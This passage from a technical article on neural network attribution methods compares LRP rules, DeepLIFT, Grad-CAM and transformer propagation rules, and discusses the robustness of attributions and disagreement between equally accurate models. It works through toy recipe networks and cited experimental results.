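Network A starts with the flour and subtracts any left over, and Network B does the same with the eggs. With 3 cups of flour and 1 egg, the two neurons have values 3 and 2 in A and 1 and 0 in B, but both networks output 1 batch.

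One common rule passes a neuron's score back only to the inputs that raised its value. In A, the neuron with value 3 receives the whole score of 1 because it raised the output and the other neuron lowered it. Its only input is flour, so the attribution is (1, 0). In B, the only neuron that raised the output gets its value from the eggs, so the attribution is (0, 1).

A cook who followed the attribution for A would buy more flour, which can't produce another batch. The gradient is (0, 1) for both networks.

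### The rules as formulas

As before, zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i sends to neuron j, which is i's activity times the weight wᵢⱼ between them. Write z⁺ for the positive part of z and z⁻ for the size of its negative part, so that z = z⁺ − z⁻. LRP-z is the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from earlier:

LRP-z: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The αβ rule handles positive and negative amounts separately:

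αβ: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the constraints α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 produces the positive-only rule used on the recipe networks:

positive-only: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Guided backpropagation passes back a modified gradient instead of dividing up the output. Its sum includes only neurons that were active on the input:

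guided backpropagation: Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · max(Rⱼ, 0)

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, define DeepLIFT through a multiplier m for each neuron, which plays the part of a derivative over a finite step:

DeepLIFT: mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (Δaⱼ / Δsⱼ) · mⱼ, and scoreᵢ = Δxᵢ · mᵢ

Here Δsⱼ is the change in neuron j's total input from the reference, and Δaⱼ is the change in its activity. This version is the Rescale rule. Shrikumar and colleagues consider its result for the min function misleading, because it gives all the credit to the smaller input. Their alternative, RevealCancel, separates the influences that raise a neuron's total input (Δ⁺) from those that lower it (Δ⁻). It then averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they could arrive:

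effect of Δ⁺ = ½ · [r(s′ + Δ⁺) − r(s′)] + ½ · [r(s′ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − r(s′ + Δ⁻)]

where r is the neuron's activation function and s′ its total input on the reference. In network A, flour raises the total input of the leftover neuron by 3 and the egg lowers it by 1. Flour's effect on that neuron is ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5, and the egg's is −0.5. Because A subtracts this neuron, flour scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the egg scores 0.5.

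The table shows the scores at (3, 1), with (0, 0) as DeepLIFT's reference.

| Rule | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Positive-only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The scores in the αβ row add up to 3 and 4, although the output is 1. The constraint α − β = 1 preserves the total only at neurons with both positive and negative inputs. A neuron with only positive inputs multiplies its score by α.

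### When LRP-z equals gradient × input

LRP-z gives the same attribution for A and B because it equals gradient × input on both. Dividing the LRP-z formula by neuron i's activity aᵢ gives

Rᵢ / aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · Rⱼ / sⱼ

An active ReLU neuron has activity aⱼ equal to its total input sⱼ, and an inactive one passes on no score. The ratio R/a therefore follows the chain rule and equals the gradient. This holds for networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, as long as sⱼ includes the bias terms. It fails for activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose output differs from its input.

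Constant terms explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence, and gradient × input is implementation-invariant, yet Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that aren't. Their example is a pair of networks that also compute the same function:

f = relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂))

g = relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂))

At (3, 1), f and g both output 1. If the constant −1 counts in the denominators, LRP-z gives the inputs scores of (3, −1) for both networks. These add up to 2 instead of 1 because the constant receives the remaining −1. If the denominators leave the constant out, the scores add up to 1, but they are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In this example, LRP-z can therefore satisfy either completeness or implementation invariance, but not both.

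DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In f, the last neuron's total input rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while its activity rises by only 1, so the rule halves both features' contributions. In g, the subtraction happens earlier and affects only x₁. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g.

The failure arises where several inputs meet in one nonlinear neuron and the propagation rule has to divide the change among them. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute it to finite differences not obeying the chain rule, but finite differences do obey it along a chain in which every step has one input, because the intermediate differences cancel.

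Gradient × input also mishandles constant terms. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a neuron that computes relu(x − 10). Gradient × input is 0 when x is below 10 and jumps to about 10 as x passes 10. At x = 10.1, it attributes 10.1 to x, although the neuron's output is only 0.1. DeepLIFT with a zero reference attributes 0.1.

### Fault or information about the mechanism

Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a fault for an attribution to differ between equivalent networks. Attribution means assigning credit for the output to the features, a definition that doesn't refer to neurons. If an architecture can represent the same function with two sets of weights, the random starting weights may determine which set training reaches, and the attribution would then depend partly on chance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly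 warns that, without implementation invariance, scores may carry information about the architecture.

Some purposes require that information, though. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) distinguishes SHAP, which explains what each feature contributes relative to a baseline, from backward rules, which explain how a score propagates through the network. Networks A and B work differently, and the difference could matter on other inputs. At (−1, −2), for example, A outputs −1 and B outputs 0. If an attribution is the same for both networks, an engineer can't use it to tell which one training produced.

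But an attribution can depend on the mechanism without describing it correctly. The positive-only rule gives the egg a score of 0 in network A, although A needs the number of eggs to work out how much flour is left over. The rule can also credit a feature that has no effect at all. For non-negative inputs,

relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₂) = x₁

so x₂ cancels out. At (3, 1) the positive-only rule passes the whole output of 3 to the first neuron, which divides it 3 to 1 between its inputs and gives (2.25, 0.75). It's true that x₂ passes through this network, but a reader who sees 0.75 would conclude that it affects the output. Sarpong and Commey note the same weakness in some LRP rules.

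Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, put the dependence on implementation to use. They rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks, g − h, in which no weight is negative. The key step is the identity

relu(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

The outputs stay the same, but the new neurons hold information that the old ones lost when a ReLU set them to zero. For the recipe, the procedure turns both A and B into g = x₁ + x₂ and h = max(x₁, x₂). An attribution method that uses only g credits both ingredients.

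Zimmermann and Loho computed attribution maps from the original and rewritten versions of the image classifier VGG-16. One map from the rewritten network had a maximum sensitivity to small input changes of 1.01, compared with 2.66 for the corresponding map from the original. The share of attribution inside the object was slightly lower, at 0.563 compared with 0.576. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting, because they also altered the gradients and dropped a final ReLU.

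If two networks compute the same function but get different attribution scores, the difference must be an error for a loan applicant who wants to know how the output responds to each input column. Someone studying how the network produces its output can accept the difference, but still needs evidence that the scores match what the neurons do.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

As scores pass down through a stack of positive-only layers, they gradually depend less on which class is being explained. Under this rule, every neuron divides its score into shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose one upper neuron sends 70% of its score to the first of two lower neurons and 30% to the second, while another upper neuron sends them 40% and 60%. If every layer uses these percentages, a score of 1 is distributed as follows.

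| Layers passed | Score started at one neuron | Score started at the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

Each further layer averages the results of the layers below it, so the gap shrinks by 70% with each one. After ten layers the gap is about 0.000006, and it is no longer possible to tell from the scores at the bottom where the score started.

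Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove a general version. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the matrices of shares, starting with the layer nearest the input, the attribution is

R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

where v holds the scores at the output. They show that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form c·γᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying by v then gives

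c · γᵀ · v = (γᵀv) · c

The term γᵀv is a single number, so the map always has the pattern c, and the scores from the later layers can change only its scale or sign. People normally rescale maps before looking at them, which removes the difference in scale too.

The theorem concerns products of infinitely many matrices and requires that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Real networks have a finite number of layers, but Sixt and colleagues found in simulations that the convergence is exponentially fast. It is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron connects to only a small area. In a layer of 1 × 1 convolutions, scores converge separately at each position in the image.

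The pattern c still depends on the image and the early layers, so two photographs get different maps. But c no longer depends on the later layers, including the last one, which distinguishes "cat" from "dog".

Negative shares can prevent this convergence. In network A, LRP-z gives the two neurons shares of 3 and −2, so the result is no longer an average. DeepLIFT also doesn't converge, even though it tracks positive and negative contributions separately. At each linear layer, a negative weight turns positive contributions into negative ones and vice versa, so the two keep mixing. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing, and DeepLIFT then converged like the other methods. Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because the theorem doesn't apply to it. It sets negative signals to zero, which makes its backward pass nonlinear.

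### Results on three networks

Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence on three image classifiers, using 200 validation images. One was a small network for the CIFAR-10 dataset, with four convolutional and two dense layers (in a dense layer, each neuron connects to every neuron in the layer before). The others were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is much deeper than the other two and has skip connections, which carry activity past some of its layers unchanged.

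One test replaces the scores at a late layer with two sets of random numbers, propagates both back, and computes the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means the late layer can change only the scale or sign of the attribution map. All the modified propagation rules tested, except LRP-z and DeepLIFT, converged to a similarity of at least 0.99. For the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even on a six-layer network.

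Keeping some negative shares did not always prevent convergence. The αβ rule converged with α = 2 and β = 1, the most common setting apart from positive-only. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues describe the maps at high values of α and β as rather noisy.

PatternAttribution, which passed both of Kindermans and colleagues' input-shift tests, also converged. Sixt and colleagues did not prove convergence for this method and used only one set of its pattern matrices, so the result is less general than that for the positive-only rule.

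For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule on VGG-16 gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across the 200 images, maps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity close to 1 under the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 under the others. Replacing the weights of later layers with random ones divided the methods in the same way.

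Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most pictures in the standard datasets contain one object, so a map that ignores the class still tends to cover the right object. They add that ignoring the class may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, local details can predict the diagnosis, and the image usually contains no evidence for another class.

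### The reply from LRP's developers

LRP's developers don't recommend using one rule throughout a network. An early recommendation also varied between networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reported that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the CaffeNet classifier, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. That stability may not count in the rule's favor, because a map that the later layers can't change will also look stable.

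Later practice varies the rule by layer. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a composite that uses LRP-z in the dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses ε-LRP near the output, a γ rule in the middle, and a special rule for pixel values near the input. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive amounts but keeps the negative ones:

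γ: Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(zᵢⱼ + γ · zᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γ · zₖⱼ⁺)] · Rⱼ

With γ = 0, the LRP-γ rule is the same as LRP-z, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. Even a small γ can affect the attributions. For the recipe at (3, 1), γ = 0.25 gives (0.58, 0.42) for network A and (0, 1) for network B.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's developers, use a composite of propagation rules for VGG-16. It lowers γ from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and uses LRP-z in the dense ones. The resulting maps show both positive and negative evidence. The rank-one theorem doesn't cover such a composite, because the shares can be negative. But the αβ results show that negative shares do not guarantee that later layers keep their influence.

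Sixt and colleagues tested the composite of LRP-z and αβ. On VGG-16, later layers could change which broad areas of the map were bright, but not the details highlighted within them, because the scores began to converge once they reached the convolutional layers. The composite did not help on ResNet-50, which averages over all positions before its single dense layer. Every position in the last convolutional layer therefore receives the same score vector, and the scores then converge as before.

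Binder and colleagues also defend LRP by arguing that some insensitivity to later layers is correct. If the early layers don't respond to a plain patch of lake, the later layers can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank whatever the later layers do. This explains why maps share their blank areas, but not why a cat and a dog that the early layers both detect should get the same scores under either label.

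The other argument is empirical. When they covered regions with blurred copies in order of attribution score, several LRP variants and guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. Both sets of results can be right, because on a photograph with one main object, a map of what the middle layers detected can identify the regions that matter even if it would look the same for another class. Occlusion scores for the predicted class alone don't test whether a map differs between classes.

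An experiment with DeepLIFT also supports mixing rules. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, with planted copies of two short patterns. One task was to detect whether both patterns were present. The Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the two when applied in every layer, and RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier scores. Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer worked best. Their explanation is that the convolutional layers detect single patterns, where weak signals are probably noise, while the dense layer combines the patterns.

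### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM stops at a hidden layer, by convention the last convolutional one. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), the usual reason is that this layer should offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. The detail is still limited, because the last convolutional layers in ResNet-50, for example, have a 7 × 7 grid for a standard 224 × 224 pixel image, so adjacent cells are 32 pixels apart.

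An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Grad-CAM's formula works poorly there because it averages the derivative over the whole grid. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the derivative is the same everywhere, so averaging loses nothing. In earlier layers, an edge may count for a class in one place and against it in another. Suppose a grid has two cells, each with activity 1, and the derivatives are 1 and −1. Their average is 0, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of 0.

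LayerCAM, a variant designed for earlier layers, multiplies each cell by its own derivative:

LayerCAM = ReLU( Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) · Aᵏ )

where y is the class score and the multiplication is cell by cell. In the same example it gives (1, 0).

Zimmermann and Loho show that LayerCAM's results on VGG-16 depend on the choice of layer. Moving from layer 2 to layer 14 (in the software's numbering) halved the maximum sensitivity to small input changes. It also raised a score based on altering the highlighted pixels, where higher is better, from 2.19 to 2.47. But the brightest point fell on the object in 80% of images instead of 86%. LRP with the γ rule showed a similar trade-off. Stopping it at layer 14 instead of continuing to the input raised the pixel-altering score from 1.92 to 2.26 but lowered the share of attribution inside the object from 0.615 to 0.577. They chose these layers by optimising over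 several, so an arbitrary layer could do worse on all the measures.

Grad-CAM isn't implementation-invariant either. An inserted layer can add 2 to every cell of one grid, and the constant terms in the next layer can be corrected so that the output stays the same. If that grid has weight 1, a map with values (2, −1) before the final ReLU becomes (4, 1), so a region that was blank is now highlighted. Rescaling a grid doesn't change the map, because the derivative shrinks by the same factor as the activity grows.

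### Propagation in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, contain two operations that the original rules don't handle. They split the input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. In an attention layer, each token computes a weighted average of the "value" vectors of the tokens it can draw on:

outputₜ = Σₖ Aₜₖ · vₖ

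The network computes the attention weights Aₜₖ, which add up to 1, from the same input as the values, so the output contains products of two quantities that both depend on the features. For a product a·v = 2 · 3 = 6, gradient × input gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12 instead of 6.

The other operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the features by the same positive number leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring that constant, Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions implies that the gradient × input scores add up to 0, whatever the output is. The total attribution score can therefore rise or fall as it passes through attention and LayerNorm, for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

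*Playing the Network Backward* describes two kinds of remedy. Conservative propagation (2022) and DAVE (2026), a method for image transformers, treat the attention weights and LayerNorm statistics as constants and pass scores only through the values. AttnLRP (2024) also passes scores back through the calculation of the attention weights.

Treating the attention weights as constant makes the attributions add up to the output again, but leaves out why the network attended to a token. Suppose a word in a question makes the network attend 80% to a token with value 1 and 20% to a token with value 0, so the output is 0.8. With the weights held constant, the attribution correctly credits the full 0.8 to the token with value 1, which supplied it. The question word gets nothing, even though a different word might reverse the weights and reduce the output to 0.2.

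These rules also violate implementation invariance by design. In the product 2 · 3, holding either factor constant gives the other a score of 6. Multiplication is symmetric, so the attribution depends only on which factor is labeled as attention in the architecture.

*Playing the Network Backward* develops a new family of rules by describing propagation as a game between two players, one for positive and one for negative contributions. Its Routing Game reproduces the αβ rule exactly on ReLU networks when its temperature setting, τ, is 1. The game divides the score in proportion to z^(1/τ), where z is the size of a contribution, so lower temperatures concentrate the score on the largest contributions. Two contributions of 3 and 1 get 75% and 25% of the score at τ = 1, but 90% and 10% at τ = 0.5.

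The experiments compare these rules with existing ones on ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The first two columns of results cover 565 test images, and the last covers a random 200 of them. The experimenters chose each method's settings by how well its maps matched the object in 50 other images, except in the αβ row, where the settings are fixed.

| Method | Share of attribution inside the object (higher is better) | Output score as top pixels change (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
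|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| LRP with the γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

A different rule comes first in each column. The tuned Routing Game puts the most attribution inside the object, but AttnLRP is better at finding pixels that affect the output. Tuning the Routing Game for faithfulness instead improved its middle-column result to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. Localisation is a weaker sign of faithfulness because a sharper map can leave out background that the classifier uses.

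When the Routing Game used the ordinary gradient inside the attention blocks instead of holding the weights constant, the share inside the object fell from 0.711 to 0.624. Temperature had a larger effect. Around the chosen settings, raising τ from 0.3 to 1 reduced the share from 0.723 to 0.461 with the same network and images.

There is less evidence for language models. *Playing the Network Backward* reports tests only on images and leaves open whether the gains carry over to other kinds of data. It cites work from 2025 and 2026 that uses attributions to find the attention heads that retrieve facts from a prompt and to steer generated text towards instructions or evidence. Attribution errors matter more in these uses than in a heatmap, because they can change which parts of the model researchers study or what text the model produces.

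## Robustness to changes that leave the prediction alone

The paired networks in the previous section computed exactly the same function. People more often deal with two inputs or two models that are only nearly the same, such as a photograph and a slightly noisier copy, or a classifier before and after retraining. Even when the prediction hardly changes, the attribution often changes more than a user would expect, sometimes because of the attribution method and sometimes because the model really behaves differently.

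### Measuring robustness

For changes to the input, a common measure is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the attribution per unit of distance:

local Lipschitz constant = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the attribution for x, and the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within some radius r of x. Max-sensitivity leaves out the division:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x + ε)‖, over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

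Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with an average over random changes ε.

In the recipe example, min(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (0, 1) at (1.01, 1) and (1, 0) at (0.99, 1). The attribution changes by √2, or about 1.41, over a distance of 0.02, so the local Lipschitz constant is at least about 71. This constant grows without limit as the starting point approaches the line where the two amounts are equal, while max-sensitivity stays at about 1.41.

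Researchers cannot check every nearby input, so they usually try a fixed number of random changes and keep the largest result, which can only underestimate the true maximum. Halving every score also halves both measures without making the attribution any more trustworthy, which is why Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, work with normalised scores.

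For changes to the model, the question is whether two models f and f′ with similar outputs get similar attributions for the same input:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ C · max |f − f′|

The maximum is the largest gap between the two models' outputs, either over every possible input or only over realistic ones. Implementation invariance is the special case in which the gap is zero everywhere. (The constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues changes the input and the model together, so that the output stays the same.)

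### Why a gradient can change when the output barely does

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), cited by Lin and colleagues, found that minor changes to an image could substantially change its attribution while the prediction stayed the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested LIME, SHAP and occlusion and found that similar inputs could get very different attributions. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) found the same in ReLU networks for inputs with similar predictions, and showed that smoothing the network reduces the effect. Because of this sensitivity, someone can deliberately alter an input or a model to produce a misleading attribution without changing the prediction.

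For gradient methods, the explanation is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(100x)

which is a straight line with a tiny ripple. At x = 0, the output is 0 and the slope is 2. At x = 0.031, the output is 0.031 and the slope is 0. The feature goes from having twice the line's effect to having none, although the output never strays more than 0.01 from the line.

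Differentiating a ripple a·sin(ωx) multiplies its height by ω, so its slope reaches aω and its curvature reaches aω². Smoothing by averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple by exp(−ω²σ²/2), which is close to 1 for slow ripples and close to 0 for fast ones. The table shows ripples of height 0.01.

| Frequency ω | Largest slope | Largest curvature | Largest slope after smoothing with σ = 0.03 |
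|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |

In the example, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.03 therefore gives a score between 0.99 and 1.01 everywhere.

With more than one feature, an input can also move in a direction that hardly affects the output. Take f = x₁ + 50·x₂² at (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0). Moving to (1, 0.02) raises the output only from 1 to 1.02 but changes the gradient to (1, 2), so x₂ goes from a score of zero to the highest score. In general, a small step ε changes the gradient by about H·ε, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the step is at right angles to the gradient, the output changes by only about ½·εᵀHε, which is far smaller than the gradient change when the step is short.

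A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so it has no curvature in the ordinary sense. Its slope changes abruptly at the borders between the pieces, as the recipe's does where the two amounts are equal. Smoothing helps here too, because if f never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the gradient of its smoothed version never changes by more than about 0.8·L/σ per unit. For the recipe with σ = 1, the exact SmoothGrad score for flour is 0.497 at (1.01, 1) and 0.503 at (0.99, 1), a difference of 0.006, while the plain gradient changes by 1 between the same points.

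That robustness holds for the exact average. When each score is estimated from 50 noisy copies, its standard error is about 0.07, more than ten times the change in score between the two inputs. Two runs on the same input would usually differ by more than that change, unless they used the same noise.

Decker and colleagues measured average sensitivity and max-sensitivity on five image classifiers. SmoothGrad was less sensitive than the plain gradient on all five by both measures, but the difference was much smaller than in the examples above. On VGG-16, the max-sensitivity was 1.21 for the gradient, 1.07 for Integrated Gradients, 0.91 for SmoothGrad and 0.65 for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation was the least sensitive single method on three of the five networks, but this is a weak reason to use it, since Sixt and colleagues found that a network's later layers have little influence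 on the maps it produces.

Decker and colleagues also averaged the maps from several methods, with weights chosen for each prediction. Weights that minimised average sensitivity lowered max-sensitivity on VGG-16 to 0.54. Weights chosen for faithfulness gave a less robust mixture, with a max-sensitivity of 0.83.

A smoothed attribution measures the average slope around x instead of the slope at x. Another option is to smooth the network itself, for example by penalising large weights during training. The attribution then still measures the slope at x, but for a different model.

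### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier can also give exactly the same probabilities for every input and still have different logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, because the factor exp g cancels:

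exp(S(c) + g) / Σₖ exp(S(k) + g) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

The gradient of every logit, however, changes by ∂g/∂x.

Suppose a classifier has a cat logit of 2x₁ and a dog logit of 0, and x₂ is the brightness of one corner of the picture. Adding 5x₂ to both logits gives 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. The probability of "cat" still depends only on x₁, but the gradient of the cat logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so the corner becomes the top feature. Occlusion has the same problem. If x₂ = 1, occluding the corner by setting x₂ to 0 lowers the new cat logit by 5.

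Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because the two cat logits are different functions. The usual training loss doesn't either, because it depends only on the probabilities. Factors such as the architecture, the starting weights and any penalty on large weights influence which g a network ends up with.

Gradients of probabilities are immune to the shift. By the chain rule,

∂P(c)/∂x = P(c) · [ ∂S(c)/∂x − Σₖ P(k) · ∂S(k)/∂x ]

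Because the probabilities add up to 1, adding ∂g/∂x to every logit gradient adds ∂g/∂x to both the first term and the weighted average, and the two additions cancel.

This immunity requires the probabilities to be exactly the same throughout a neighbourhood of x. If they are only nearly the same, one model can have a small, fast ripple that the other lacks, and the gradients can differ greatly. Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about the gradient of the training loss, which can change a lot even when the loss does not. Probability gradients also shrink towards zero for confident predictions. The difference between two logits, such as S(cat) − S(dog), avoids both the shift and the shrinking, but the user has to choose the class to compare with.

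The argument shows that logit gradients could be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are in trained networks, where they often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating each logit as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical an image is of that logit's class. The gradient of the cat logit then shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of a cat. Adding g changes how typical the image is overall without changing the odds between classes.

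They tested the idea on a ResNet classifier for the CIFAR-100 dataset by training it to fit the density of the images as well as their labels. Improving the density fit made the gradients more structured and better at explaining predictions, and worsening it had the opposite effect. The extra training objective lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If the explanation is right, a clear-looking gradient of the "cat" logit can partly reflect what cats look like, including features the classifier doesn't need to tell cats from dogs.

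There is still no standard choice between explaining a network's probabilities and explaining its logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two.

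### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Separately trained models can agree on predictions for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, with three random seeds. It then compared 93,510 pairs of Shapley value attributions, using only the rows that all five models labeled the same, on average 68% of test rows.

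In 76.8% of pairs, the two models' top three features differed by at least one. This figure covers 20 datasets, and the paper doesn't explain the omission of the other four. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of pairs. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

The 76.8% figure overstates the disagreement, because it counts two models as different even if they share two of their top three features. Only 8.0% of pairs had no top feature in common. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, XGBoost, a tree-based model, gave 38% of the weight to prior convictions and 24% to age, while the logistic regression gave 42% to age and 29% to prior convictions. The main reason given to the defendant would depend on the model, although both models ranked the same two features highest.

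Two predictions also count as "the same" if only their labels match. One model may give a defendant a 51% chance of reoffending and another 95%, and there is no reason to expect identical attributions for those two outputs. The logistic regression was somewhat less accurate too, averaging 79% compared with 82 to 83% for the tree models.

Thackshanaramana B concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, because trees, unlike linear models, can represent interactions between features. The main evidence is that, on identical training data, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice.

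Other results in the paper also weaken the conclusion. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 for models of different types. About 70% of tree–tree pairs also differed in a top-three feature, judging from the overall figure and the 87.6% for tree–linear pairs.

The study also computed Shapley values with TreeSHAP, an exact method for trees, for the tree models and with KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. The paper's formula for trees replaces absent features conditionally, while its formula for linear models uses plain averages. The two are equivalent only when the features are independent. If the software followed these formulas, part of the gap comes from the difference in value functions.

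The rest is likely to be a true difference between the models. Suppose a table contains both monthly and annual salary, standardised so that x₁ = x₂ in every row. Model A computes 3x₁ and model B computes 3x₂. The two models make identical predictions for every real applicant, but for an applicant at (1, 1) the interventional Shapley values are (3, 0) for A and (0, 3) for B. Both attributions are correct, because if the applicant corrected only the monthly figure on the form, A's output would change and B's would not.

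Conditional sampling gives both models the attributions (1.5, 1.5), because each column's value can be determined from the other's. But the applicant needs the attributions for the model the bank uses, and different attributions for another model are not evidence that those are wrong.

Even networks that differ only in their random starting weights can get different attributions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and trained 20 text classifiers on news articles. They kept everything else fixed, including the order of the training data, and discarded networks whose accuracy was more than 5% below the best. The average distance between two networks' output probabilities was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

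The networks' top features and signs still differed widely for most datasets and methods. The logit shift can't explain this for the gradient methods, because Müller and colleagues took gradients of probabilities. Too few samples are also an unlikely explanation, since the researchers first increased the number of samples until most attributions settled.

The results again depended on the agreement measure. On the simpler tabular datasets, the gradient methods gave similar attributions across networks by straight-line distance, but not by overlap of the top features. This is probably because confident predictions have tiny probability gradients, so the distances between those gradients are also tiny, even if the feature rankings differ.

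One practical response is to compare several models before relying on an attribution. Thackshanaramana B averages the rank correlations between all pairs of models that make the same prediction for a row. Where the average of four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's attribution agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% where the average was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well on other data. A high average shows only that the choice of model made little difference, not that any of the attributions is faithful.

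### Bounds for methods that remove features

Occlusion, Shapley values and other removal-based methods don't use the model's gradient, so they can be robust even where the gradient is not. Lin and colleagues prove this for models whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Their argument begins with v(S), the output when only the features in S are present. If the replacements for absent features don't depend on the input, moving from x to x′ changes v(S) by at most L·‖x − x′‖. A feature's score is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most twice that amount. Combining d features by straight-line distance multiplies the limit by √d:

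‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

The same reasoning gives a bound for changes to the model:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d · max |f − f′|

Both bounds hold for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out scores. LIME's bound depends on its kernel and other settings.

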